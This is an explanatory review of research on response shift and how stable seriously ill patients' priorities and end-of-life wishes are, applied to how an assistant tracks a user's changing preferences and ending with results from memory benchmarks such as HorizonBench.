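How often researchers find a shift depends a great deal on how they look for it. The 2023 review gives these figures for the main methods:

| Method | Tests that found a shift | Patients classed as having shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 39.2% of 1,004 | Not available |
| Structural equation models | 7.7% of 3,139 | Not available |
| Individualized methods, such as the SEIQoL | 74.2% of 31 | 68.2% (reprioritization or reconceptualization) |
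| Regression methods that classify patients | 81.8% of 44 | 30.3% (recalibration), 15.2% (reprioritization) |

The then-test finds more shifts than structural equation models partly because it also picks up forgetting and patients' beliefs about how they must have changed. Researchers using the then-test also tend to test each area of health separately, without correcting for the number of tests. With a structural equation model, they usually begin with one overall test, which gives some protection against false alarms. But these models can only detect shifts that affect most of the patients and a minority of the questions. Researchers also use them to test for reprioritization and reconceptualization, which were found in 3.7% of tests, compared with 16.4% for recalibration.

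The gap between 68.2% and 15.2% is more important for an assistant, because both figures are shares of patients and concern what matters to them. An individualized method can class a patient as changed because she forgot an area of life or reworded it. Regression methods infer priorities from how well the answers about each area predict an overall rating, and they can miss a real change. So the higher figure probably includes some patients whose values stayed the same, and the lower one probably omits some whose values changed. Both figures come from a handful of studies, all of which had found a shift.

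In the 2024 analysis, the choice of method explained more of the variation in whether a test found a shift than any other factor the researchers measured. Patients' medical conditions and treatments explained almost none of the variation between groups. We therefore can't treat a percentage from one method as the proportion of seriously ill people who change, although illness may still affect people's standards and priorities.

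### What averages hide

An average can hide large shifts in individual patients. The then-test's median recalibration is 0.22, so if individual patients' shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average shift is 4.4 points. About one patient in six would have shifted by more than 24 points in the same direction as the average, and about four in ten would have shifted in the opposite direction. Some of that spread would come from forgetfulness and careless answering, but we can't tell how much from the average alone.

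Studies that questioned individual patients did find shifts in both directions. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues describe one in which researchers asked cancer patients why they had re-rated their earlier fatigue. Of the 65 patients with usable comments, 51 said their answers were equivalent, and most of these were physically unchanged. Among the other 14, eleven said that some of their new ratings gave a more favourable picture of their earlier state, and six said that some gave a less favourable one, with three patients reporting both.

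In another of the studies, researchers asked 521 people with HIV/AIDS to rate again what their quality of life had been six months earlier. For 247 of them, the new rating differed from the original by more than one point on a ten-point scale. Their explanations included better or worse health, treatment and taking better care of themselves, as well as recalibration. The researchers coded no explanations as recalibration in the group whose ratings agreed. This suggests that some of the large differences reflected a new standard, but also that a large difference alone is not enough to show that a person's standard changed.

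### Time and the course of illness

Researchers find more and larger shifts when they leave more time between questionnaires. In the 2024 analysis, the probability of finding a shift was 0.16 for intervals of less than a month and 0.27 for intervals of more than a year. The average size of a shift was 0.27 for the shorter intervals and 0.45 for the longer ones.

People's standards may well drift further from where they started as an illness goes on, but these figures are weak evidence for it. They compare different studies, not the same patients at different times, and the figure of 0.45 comes from only 14 groups. Most of the sizes also come from the then-test, and patients who have to think back more than a year are likely to remember less, so some of what looks like a larger shift could be worse memory.

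The average shift was 0.31 for people with cancer and 0.41 for people with no medical condition. The second figure is based on six groups and is very imprecise, so we shouldn't conclude that healthy people shift more. But researchers can find a sizeable "shift" even in people without a serious illness. These people may change their standards for other reasons, or the methods may be measuring something else.

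Shifts seem to depend less on the diagnosis than on whether something has happened to change how a person thinks about their health. According to *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* (Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), chronically ill people whose health is stable are less likely to shift, while people whose health improves can also do so, for example after getting a hearing aid. Family members who care for a patient may change too. An assistant that watches for new priorities only when a user's health gets worse would miss some of these changes.

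### What patients say has changed

Interviews better show what the shifts consist of. In the 14 interview studies that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues brought together, patients often described lowering their expectations or comparing themselves with people who were worse off. Among the stem-cell transplant patients, 54% had changed their idea of what counted as a good quality of life. Some called theirs good "for their age", or good considering what they had been through.

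New priorities were usually about other people. Men with prostate cancer came to rely more on family, as the transplant patients had. People on dialysis, which does the work of failing kidneys, first talked about thriving and later about surviving. As their health declined, support from their family and not being a burden mattered more to them. Some eventually decided to stop treatment because they could no longer live in a way that fitted their priorities.

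The proportion of patients who reported new priorities varied widely between studies. It was 57% among the transplant patients. Researchers found signs of response shift in 13 of 46 people recovering from a stroke (28%). When these 13 listed the areas of life that their illness affected, six named fewer areas than they had 18 weeks earlier, and seven named completely different ones. Among 24 people with small-cell lung cancer, researchers found only one case of reprioritization.

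The difference is probably partly due to what the researchers asked. The lung cancer study was about fatigue, and a patient can answer questions about how tired she is without mentioning that she now cares more about her children than her career. The transplant patients were explaining what mattered to their quality of life. If the lawyer's assistant has only asked about her symptoms and schedule, her not mentioning new priorities is little evidence that she has none.

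Some people do not adjust at all. In interviews with 40 people who had spinal cord injuries, nine described finding new roles or new ways to contribute, and this group had the highest quality of life. Others were resigned or in despair, and said they felt stuck. An assistant that expects every patient to adjust will misunderstand these people, and may treat a complaint as a phase when it accurately describes their life.

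In ten of the 14 studies, the researchers acknowledged that there could be other explanations for what they had found:

- Patients may have misremembered how they felt before, or been unable to recall it.
- Some couldn't put their experience into words, or used different words for the same problem on different occasions.
- Other major events had happened in their lives between interviews.
- Some may have wanted to give a good impression. The researchers thought this was one reason why 15 of the 24 lung cancer patients gave fatigue scores that did not match what they said in the interview.

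Schick-Makaroff and colleagues concluded that none of these ruled out response shift. That is a weak test, since a patient may both misremember the past and have new priorities. They also included only studies in which response shift was a major focus, so the interviewers were looking for it. They count all 14 as having found evidence of it, but in one, a study of people with psoriasis, patients' ratings of fixed descriptions went up and down with no clear direction. The interviews are good evidence that priorities can change and of how this happens, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it does.

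### Measurement error or a better life?

All of these figures combine things that some researchers think we should keep separate. Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, argue that the term mixes sources of measurement error, such as recalibration, with real causes of change in quality of life, such as hedonic adaptation, in which people's feelings recover after a change in their circumstances. They propose replacing "response shift" with terms such as "scale recalibration" and "adaptation".

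Suppose two patients each rate their life at 4 out of 10 after a diagnosis and at 7 a year later. One has found things to enjoy and feels happier most days. The other feels the same as before, but has met people who are much worse off and now thinks 7 is the right number for a life like hers. Only the first patient's life has improved, so a doctor would be wrong to congratulate the second on her recovery. The US National Research Council makes the same distinction between true change and recalibration, according to *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*.

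Later papers on the definition keep the term but incorporate much of this criticism. The definition by Vanier and colleagues already leaves out real improvements in quality of life, and Sprangers and colleagues add that adaptation and response shift are distinct and need not occur together. A patient who takes a mindfulness course may cope better with her fatigue while still meaning the same thing by "tired". Someone who has just been in a car accident may answer a questionnaire differently because of the shock, before having had time to adapt. Sprangers and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to describe a treatment as designed to produce response shift, because its purpose is to help people adapt, which may or may not change how they answer questions.

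This answers the objection for recalibration, but reprioritization is harder to classify. If the lawyer now cares less about her career, losing it will hurt her less. Her life may really be going better by her own standards, and her overall rating may also mean something different because she gives work less weight. Neither "measurement error" nor "adaptation" describes this very well. The newer definition can't correct the older figures, because Sawatzky and colleagues had to accept whatever each research team had called a response shift.

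### Evidence that people really adapt

Researchers can ask people about their current mood to find out whether patients adapt or only relabel their lives. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people report their mood repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. Participants did not have to remember or sum up their lives to answer. A patient could still mean something different by "happy", but this seems less likely to affect a report of current mood than a judgement about life as a whole.

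Dialysis does still affect how people feel. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* (2025), 156 patients answered questions by telephone four times a day for a week. Many had worse mood and more fatigue after a dialysis session than at similar times on other days. Patients can be about as happy as other people on average and still have some very bad afternoons. If an assistant hears from a user mainly on those afternoons, it will get a misleading picture of how she is doing.

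A 2009 study of colostomy patients by Dylan Smith and colleagues suggests that people adapt better when they know a change is permanent. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag, and surgeons can later reverse some of them. Patients with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives in the months after the operation, while those who could hope for a reversal did not. People who are waiting for their old life to return may put off getting used to the new one. But people who expect no reversal also have more reason to lower their standards, so recalibration may have contributed.

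Some people interviewed after stoma surgery had adapted to it, and others had not. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery* (2026), a review of interview studies, describes people who gradually adapted after early distress, some of whom called it a "second chance". In *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies due to colorectal cancer* (2025), participants found life with a colostomy "endurable" but did not get used to it. Adaptation is common enough that an assistant should take a patient's report of a good life seriously, but it should not assume that any particular patient has adapted.

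### A starting assumption about one patient

The 16.3% in the 2023 review is the share of tests that found a shift, mostly in the average answers of groups, so it shouldn't be used as the probability that the lawyer's priorities have changed. The figures for individuals are more relevant. They range from 15.2% with regression methods to 57% in the transplant interviews and 68.2% with individualized methods, but none comes from a representative sample of people with advanced cancer. Before considering anything she has said, the assistant can reasonably assume that a change in her priorities is quite possible, and perhaps about as likely as not.

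The figures do not support any assumption about how large a patient's change is. It also wouldn't make sense for the assistant to correct her ratings by the average recalibration of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, because it doesn't know whether her standard has moved up, down or not at all. If she rates her pain 3 out of 10, the averages are no reason to record a 2 or a 4.

The interviews offer some guidance about which changes to look for. The lawyer's remark about quiet days at home fits the common shift from work towards family, so it is somewhat more plausible as a real change of priorities than a sudden wish to take on more cases. But some patients don't change in this way, and the note about promotion may still be accurate.

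## Do the new priorities last?

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies in which researchers asked seriously ill people about their wishes for care at least twice. The 5,711 patients had conditions such as advanced cancer, heart failure and kidney failure. Depending on the study, they said whether they would rather live longer or be comfortable, which life-sustaining treatments they would want, or where they hoped to die. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at some point.

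Murali and colleagues counted any change during a study, so a patient who wavered for a week and then went back counted the same as one who changed her mind for good. Their results may therefore make the priorities of very ill people look more short-lived than they are.

Wishes about treatment also differ from priorities in life. A patient may refuse resuscitation in March and accept it in September while caring just as much about her children. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a research review, points to evidence that choices about specific treatments do not always reflect a patient's underlying values. It also notes that most research in the area is about life-sustaining treatment. The evidence therefore bears only indirectly on whether the lawyer will still want quiet days at home next year.

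### What goes with a change of mind

Murali and colleagues looked for differences between patients who changed their wishes and those who did not. Health mattered, but not consistently. In one study, patients who felt worse were less likely to change where they wanted to die. In another, they were more likely to switch their preference to a hospital or other institution. People who had recently been in hospital tended to switch to wanting to die at home.

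Cancer patients who felt helpless or hopeless were more likely to move from wanting a longer life to wanting a better one. Distressed patients were also more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die, but some came to prefer home and others came to prefer somewhere else. An assistant that notices a user is distressed can therefore expect her wishes to be less steady, but it can't work out from her distress what she would want if she weren't distressed.

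In three studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis changed their wishes more often. In one of these studies, on heart failure, such patients tended to move towards aggressive treatment. Patients who had not accepted their illness were also more likely to change their goals.

Murali and colleagues describe health, emotion and understanding of prognosis as transient influences. A week of poor health or low mood fits that description better than a new understanding of prognosis does. If the lawyer stops caring about promotion because she learns that she has months rather than years to live, her new priority rests on better information. She is unlikely to unlearn that information, so the change could well last.

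Patients who started with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their minds, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Age and gender did not predict who would change. Advance care planning, in which patients discuss and record their wishes for future care, did not clearly make those wishes more stable. This matters for how much authority an advance directive should have.

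### More interviews, more changes

Across the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each additional interview was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). They conclude that preferences are highly dynamic and that infrequent interviews miss much of the change.

Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose each patient has a 10% chance of switching her answer between one interview and the next, for no particular reason. Over *n* interviews, the share of patients who switch at least once is

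1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 10% for two interviews, 19% for three, 27% for four and 47% for seven, the most interviews in any of the studies. The average rise is about 7 percentage points per interview, the same as Murali and colleagues found. So a study with seven interviews could find that nearly half its patients had changed, and a study with two that only a tenth had, even though both groups were equally changeable.

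Patients' preferences could seem unstable even if they never change. Suppose a patient always wants comfort more than extra time, but says the opposite in 5% of interviews because she is tired or misunderstands the question. Any two of her answers will differ 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Over seven interviews, she has a 30% chance of giving at least one answer that doesn't match the others. But her first and last answers will differ only 9.5% of the time, however many months apart they are.

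We can learn more from the time between two answers than from the number of interviews. If patients' values drift, answers given a year apart should disagree more often than answers given a week apart. Disagreement should be equally common at both intervals if the answers only vary at random.

The results of this test are mixed. Murali and colleagues found no significant link between the share of patients who changed and either the time between interviews or the total length of follow-up, but with only 15 studies they could easily have missed one. In a heart failure study they mention, which assessed patients' goals only twice in six years, fewer than a quarter of patients changed. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* describes the shifts in that same study as considerable, so readers should check the figures behind such descriptions.

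Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues did find an effect of time. In *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, they asked older adults whether certain states of health, such as a coma or chronic uncontrolled pain, would be better or worse than death. People's judgements were less stable when the interviews were further apart. For four of the five most severe states, between a quarter and a third of those who first said "worse than death" later said "better". Some of them had probably given a stray answer the first time and then returned to their usual one. But that doesn't explain why reversals were more common after longer gaps.

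Other researchers have found considerably more stability:

- In *The stability of treatment preferences*, 32% of patients with advanced cancer changed their treatment preference at least once, in no consistent direction. What they wanted at the start strongly predicted what they wanted a month later.
- In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people aged 65 or older in Granada, Spain, answered the same questionnaire twice, 18 months apart, and 86% did not change their preferences.
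- Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used a large American survey of older adults. Over eight years, 700 of 5,646 people (12%) changed whether their living will asked doctors to limit treatment.

The Spanish and American participants were not chosen for being seriously ill, and people may change their minds without updating a living will. These percentages and those in the review by Murali and colleagues also depend on how often the researchers asked, so none of them measures the rate at which ill people's values change.

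### Change within a day

Some wishes change much faster than yearly interviews can show. In Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), *Will to live in the terminally ill*, 168 cancer patients in palliative care rated their will to live twice a day throughout their hospital stay by marking a 100 mm line. The typical change was under 10 mm, whether the researchers compared ratings 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 mm over 12 hours, 49 mm over a week and 68 mm over 30 days.

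On most days a patient's will to live was close to what it had been the day before, but most patients also had at least one sharp swing. The average stay was 22 days, which allows about 44 ratings, and a patient's largest change could come from a single bad night or careless mark. The participants were also the fitter patients, as only 29% of the 585 people admitted to palliative care during the study were well enough to take part and agreed to do so.

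Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being were the best predictors of will to live. In *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, a commentary on the study, Carver points out that anxiety and depression mattered more in the earlier weeks, and shortness of breath more as death approached. A remark that sounds like despair may therefore come from a treatable symptom.

Tataryn and Chochinov later found five patterns in how the patients' will to live had developed over their whole stay, as Psychiatric News reported. In *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (2025), Julião, Antunes and colleagues found the same patterns among hospital patients in Portugal and Spain who rated their will to live once a day for 30 days. Nine in ten of these patients had cancer.

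| Will to live over the period | Canada (164 patients) | Portugal and Spain (104 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | 58% | 54% |
| Steadily moderate | 11% | 17% |
| Steadily low | 3% | 4% |
| Falling | 18% | 22% |
| Rising | 10% | 3% |

In both groups, about three-quarters of patients had no clear trend, and most of these wanted to live throughout. The Canadian patients looked steady even though many of them had swings of 33 mm in half a day, because a trend smooths out such swings.

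Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings, on a scale from 0 (the strongest will to live) to 10 (none). They called a patient's will to live steady if the line did not end far from where it began, even if her ratings varied widely from day to day. For example, if a patient has equal numbers of good and bad days, spread evenly over a month, and rates her will to live at 1 on the good days and 5 on the bad ones, her line is flat at about 3 and she counts as having a steadily high will to live. The researchers also treated a slope of up to 0.1 points a day as steady, which allows a drift of about three points in a month.

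An assistant that revised its notes after every bleak remark would mostly be recording temporary swings. But if it treated every such remark as temporary, it would miss the one patient in five whose will to live was really fading.

The Canadian patients whose will to live rose had the worst nausea of any group when they arrived. *Psychiatric News* suggests that relieving nausea may help patients recover the wish to live. That is plausible, but this group had only 16 patients, and they differed from the others in several ways. For example, they were the most likely to live with a partner.

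### Before and after a hospital stay

A hospital stay can also change what people want for a while. To measure this, researchers need to know what people wanted beforehand, and they seldom do. In one American project, researchers interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart. The 88 who spent more than 48 hours in hospital had an extra interview about two weeks after they came home. At each interview, people said whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in four imagined cases of serious illness.

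Soon after leaving hospital, people wanted less treatment than they had at the yearly interview before their stay. By the next yearly interview, several months later, they wanted almost as much as they had before the stay. The dip was larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments.

A researcher's conclusion depends on when people are interviewed. A researcher who compared only the interview before the hospital stay with the one two weeks after it would think people had learned from illness to want less treatment. One who compared only the two yearly interviews would think nothing had changed. Researchers need all three interviews to see that the change was temporary.

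The wishes people expressed after leaving hospital may have been better informed rather than distorted, because people who have just seen intensive care up close know something about it that they may forget within a year. The figures are also averages, and some people may have changed for good while others returned to their old view or went past it. But if the lawyer talked about quiet days at home shortly after an emergency admission, there is some reason to think the wish could weaken as she recovers.

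### Two years with a serious illness

Another group of researchers followed 226 people aged 60 or older with advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease for up to two years. Participants were asked to imagine an illness that would kill them unless they spent at least a month in hospital and had major treatment, such as surgery or a breathing machine. The interviewer asked whether they would accept this if it was certain to restore their present health. Those who said yes were asked again with a 50% chance of success, and the interviewer then raised or lowered the odds to find the lowest chance each person would accept.

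As a group, these people became only slightly less willing to accept burdensome treatment or risk severe disability. Those who were more disabled, had a poorer quality of life or expected to die sooner were less willing than the rest. Declining health therefore seems to have gradually changed what people wanted, in addition to any short-lived effects.

Individuals were much less consistent. Among 189 people with the same illnesses, interviewed at least every four months, 35% went back and forth on burdensome treatment, for example becoming more willing to have it and then less. 48% went back and forth on whether they would risk a physical disability to avoid death, and 49% on whether they would risk a mental one. Reversals were more common among people whose health varied, but they were also common among those whose health was stable.

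The researchers took this as a sign that passing influences shape these preferences, rather than stable core values. But answers could also vary this way if people's values were stable and the question was a close call for them. Suppose a woman has always thought that major treatment is worth having if its chance of working is about 50% or higher. Asked about a treatment with a 50% chance, she might say yes in January, no in May and yes in September without having changed her view. She would probably give the same answer every time if the chance were 99%.

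The lawyer, for example, could easily give different answers from week to week if the assistant asks about a case she finds only just worth taking. That variation would tell the assistant little about whether her priorities were changing. A refusal of the sort of case she would once have accepted without hesitation would be much better evidence of a change.

### Some goals are steadier than others

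The closest evidence on broader priorities comes from a London study, *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020). Its participants were frail older people, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill. Up to three times over six months, they rated the importance of six aims of care from 0 to 4 and then named the most important.

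| Aim | Rated important at the start | Stable rating over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extend life | 43% | 61% |
| Improve quality of life | 81% | 80% |
| Remain independent | 86% | 86% |
| Be comfortable | 89% | 86% |
| Support those close to me | 77% | 82% |
| Stay out of hospital | 82% | 81% |

Etkind and colleagues called a rating stable if it never moved by more than one point. By that standard, the wish to live longer was the least stable, and the wishes to be comfortable and independent were the most stable. The scale may explain part of the difference. Nearly everyone rated comfort at 3 or 4, so they would have had to lower their rating by at least two points for it to count as a change. Ratings for extending life were divided, with many at either end of the scale.

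People's choice of their most important aim was much less stable than their ratings. Of the people who answered at least twice, 82% named a different aim at least once. The choice changed from one interview to the next 66% of the time.

Two-thirds of them could choose differently every three months without their values changing. If someone cares equally about three aims and picks one at random each time, her choice will change two-thirds of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. In-depth interviews with 17 of the patients support this explanation. Those with several aims at once, or aims that applied only in a particular situation, tended to change which one they put first, but not how important they said each one was.

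The lawyer's note that promotion comes before everything else is a ranking of this kind. It was a poor record of what she wanted even when she was well. If she later puts time at home first, her career may still matter to her nearly as much as it did, so the assistant would learn more by asking how important each is.

The interviews also showed that family support, a slow recovery, long-term goals and experience of care, good or bad, helped keep people's preferences steady. A man in his early nineties wanted to keep being looked after at home because it was going well, and a woman in her late eighties wanted to stay out of hospital because she had disliked being there. Preferences that fitted a person's wider values, such as independence, also seemed to last. When preferences changed, people had usually become aware of something new about their health, or something else had happened in their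 lives.

Etkind and colleagues concluded that preferences were largely stable, whereas Murali and colleagues concluded that they were unstable. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as a change. Etkind and colleagues ignored one-point changes in ratings, while Murali and colleagues counted any change and used the highest figure when a study reported several. However, some of the studies Murali and colleagues reviewed treated patients who dropped out as stable, which would have lowered the amount of change they found.

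### Treating depression and asking again

Researchers can test more directly whether a wish depends on a passing state by removing the state and asking the patient again. They have done this with depression, which doctors can often treat.

In *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994) asked 43 older people with major depression which life-sustaining treatments they would want, once when they entered a psychiatric ward and again when they left. By then, 24 were in remission. Most patients whose depression lifted did not want more treatment than before, but 11 of the 43 (26%) clearly did. These 11 had been more severely depressed and more hopeless at the start, and more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits.

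*The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy* (Lee and Ganzini, 1994) compared older medical patients who had mild to moderate depression with patients who did not. The study reinterviewed 34 depressed patients and 40 others within six months. On average, preferences did not change significantly, even among those who had recovered, but the depressed patients' answers were less consistent than the others' for every treatment except resuscitation. Depression seems to have made their answers more variable without pushing them all in one direction.

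Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996), an Australian team, got a different result in *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*. They asked 22 older people, most of them moderately depressed, which of seven treatments they would accept for a sudden life-threatening illness. Among the 18 whose depression improved, the average number of treatments they wanted rose from 4.0 to 6.1 for an illness with a good chance of recovery. When recovery was uncertain, it rose only from 2.3 to 3.4, which could have been due to chance.

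Hooper and colleagues discuss why their results differ from those of Ganzini and colleagues. Hooper's patients were mostly women, while 81% of Ganzini's American patients were men. Hooper's team also waited about three months before asking again, while Ganzini's waited less than four weeks, and wishes may recover more slowly than mood. The longer wait also gave other things more time to change, and there was no comparison group to show whether they had. Ganzini's team counted an increase only when a patient wanted at least three more of the 14 treatments, and a lower threshold would have given a different result.

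None of these patients was chosen for being close to death, and all answered questions about imagined illnesses. Still, the three studies agree that severe depression with hopelessness can change what a person wants, and that the earlier wishes sometimes return when the depression is treated. Milder depression is a much weaker reason to discount what someone says, although the evidence on moderate depression is divided. If the lawyer seems a little low when she says she wants quiet days, her mood alone doesn't show that she would want something else if she felt better.

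### Feeling changed and having changed

People who have been seriously ill often say that the illness changed what matters to them. Most of the interview evidence that patients have new priorities depends on these accounts. To check them, researchers need measurements from before the illness.

In 2009 Patricia Frazier and colleagues twice measured things such as students' relationships and outlook on life. The 122 students who went through a traumatic event between the two measurements also filled in a questionnaire about how much they had grown as a result of it. Their answers were generally unrelated to how much their scores had changed. Students who felt they had grown more also tended to have become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved tended to have become less distressed. Believing that something good came out of a bad experience may be a way of coping with it.

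Findings from students who have had a traumatic experience may not apply to cancer patients, and a few months may be too short for deep changes to appear in such scores. But Etkind and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch in frail older patients. Some expected their preferences to stay the same but then gave different answers in the questionnaires, while others expected to change and did not.

This makes a patient's account of how she has changed weak evidence of how much she has changed, but it is less of a problem for finding out what she wants now. The lawyer may be wrong that she used to care only about work and still be right that she would now rather be at home. Unlike most researchers, her assistant also has a note of what she said before she fell ill. But the note records only one remark, and she may have made it when work was unusually important to her, such as the week she was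 up for promotion.

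## What do today's assistants do when a user's preferences change?

An assistant can keep following the lawyer's note about promotion long after she has stopped caring about it. It can also make the opposite mistake, replacing the note with one about quiet days because of what she typed on one bad afternoon, and still be turning cases away once she has recovered and wants them. Most existing tests check whether an assistant keeps an old preference too long, and very few check whether it stores a passing preference as a lasting one. Most of the tests use simulated users, and none has followed seriously ill people.

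### Changes that the user never mentions

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants handle changes in preference that users do not announce. In its opening example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice, but never says so. If she asks whether a boss should care more about respect or popularity, an assistant that replies with more questions is relying on a preference she stated earlier and no longer holds.

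Real chat logs are little use for such a test, because nobody knows when a real user's preferences changed. Li and colleagues therefore simulated users. Their software first sets what a user prefers at each point over six months, and language models then write conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of being one that changes the user's preferences. For those, a language model invents an event that would alter two to five related preferences, and the user mentions the event without mentioning the new preferences. Later conversations reflect the new preferences in some histories, but in others the event is the only clue.

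The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. For each question, a model reads the user's history, about as long as a 400-page book, and picks the most suitable of five replies. The replies differ only in the preference they serve. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually serves the old preference. For example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a boost before a radio debate, the right reply is three steps for the next day, and the outdated one is a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall.

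Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. This removed questions with an obvious answer but left many whose right answer looks unlikely.

When the models chose a wrong reply, all 25 picked the outdated one more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies (29.2% of errors on average, compared with 25%). All 25 were also less accurate when a preference had changed (25.1% on average) than when it had not (27.9%).

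These differences are small. Models that get nearly three-quarters of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong are having trouble using the history at all. How often the errors favored the old preference also depended on which language model had written the questions. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of the errors on questions by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on questions by the other two models, about what an even spread would give.

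In other versions of the test, the outdated reply accounted for a much larger share of errors, at 47.7% when the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks and 54.3% when the researchers included easier questions. So models tend to fall back on old preferences, but the strength of this tendency varies too much between sets of questions to be summarized in a single figure.

Repeating the new preference didn't reliably help the models either. It came up more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories. On the questions written by two of the three language models, the 25 tested models were less accurate in those histories than in the ones where the old preference came up more often.

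The difficulty seems to extend beyond simulated users. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, and found that even the strongest models reached a ceiling when updating stored memories. However, a language model helped write the updates.

### One sentence that states the change

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions about changed preferences. To find out whether the models were missing relevant facts because the history was long, the researchers cut the history down to the relevant conversations. Then they added one sentence in which the user says what her preference has become since the event.

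| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% correct | 63.5% correct |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change helped both, by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). The models had trouble inferring the new preference from the event, even when the event was in their input.

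To check whether any extra sentence would have the same effect, the researchers had the user say instead that she had finally cleared out her email inbox after the event. This made no difference to GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 4 Argon gained 4.6 points, nearly half of what it gained from the real statement. That gain could be chance, but the inbox sentence also mentions the event again, and the reminder alone may have helped.

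Even after the user stated her new preference, GPT-6 Astra chose the reply that fit her old one in about a quarter of the questions. Some of the remaining errors may come from unclear replies. When shown a single reply and asked which preference it served, each model agreed with the researchers' label about 82% of the time.

People don't always infer the intended preference either. For 60 of the questions, three annotators saw the user's old preference and what she had said about the event, then chose which of five preferences she would have now. A majority picked the intended one for 86.7% of these questions, but all three did for only 70%. Being asked about the user after the event may also have led them to expect a change.

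The lawyer has already given her assistant the kind of plain statement that helped these models. Under this test, an assistant that still presents the large case as good news fails. But the simulated users always mean what they say about their new preferences, whereas the lawyer may have been describing how she felt that afternoon.

### How often events change real people

Li and colleagues wanted the simulation to reflect how often events change what people want, so they surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and named six of their preferences that it might affect. They rated these preferences on a seven-point scale, then again two weeks later.

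The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least 3 points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).

The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 45.7% with a 2-point cut-off and 69.6% with a 1-point cut-off. So in many of the other 82.5% of events, several ratings still moved by a point or two, and in some a single preference may have moved sharply.

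We also can't tell how many of the changes the events caused. The researchers left out events that participants had cancelled or postponed, so there is no comparison with two weeks in which nothing special happened. Ratings also vary by chance. If each of the six ratings had a 13% chance of moving by 3 points or more for no particular reason, independently of the others, the share of events with at least two such moves would be

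1 − 0.87⁶ − 6 × 0.13 × 0.87⁵ = 0.18

or about what the study found. People probably don't change a rating by 3 points at random that often, but some of the 17.5% is likely to be noise.

These results sit awkwardly with the test they were meant to support. In the events that met the standard, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved sharply. The chance that a given preference moved sharply as part of such a group was therefore

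0.175 × 2.61 / 6 = 0.076

or about 8%, even though participants had picked these preferences because they expected them to be affected. In the benchmark, by contrast, 59% of the questions are about preferences that have changed. An assistant that always kept the old preference could score at most 41% there. With the people in the survey, it would have avoided a serious mistake about nine times in ten.

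The benchmark is still useful because it tests whether a model can recognise a change when there is one, and its simulated events change preferences about as often as the real ones did. The risk comes when developers use such questions for training, which Li and colleagues suggest as a future use. A language model invented an event to explain each changed preference. A model trained on these examples could learn to predict new preferences after a promotion or a diagnosis, even though most real events are followed by no such upheaval.

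A model that infers changes too readily will lose marks on the questions about unchanged preferences. But none of the wrong replies in those questions is written to reflect an overreaction to a recent event, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model overreacted or that it forgot the preference.

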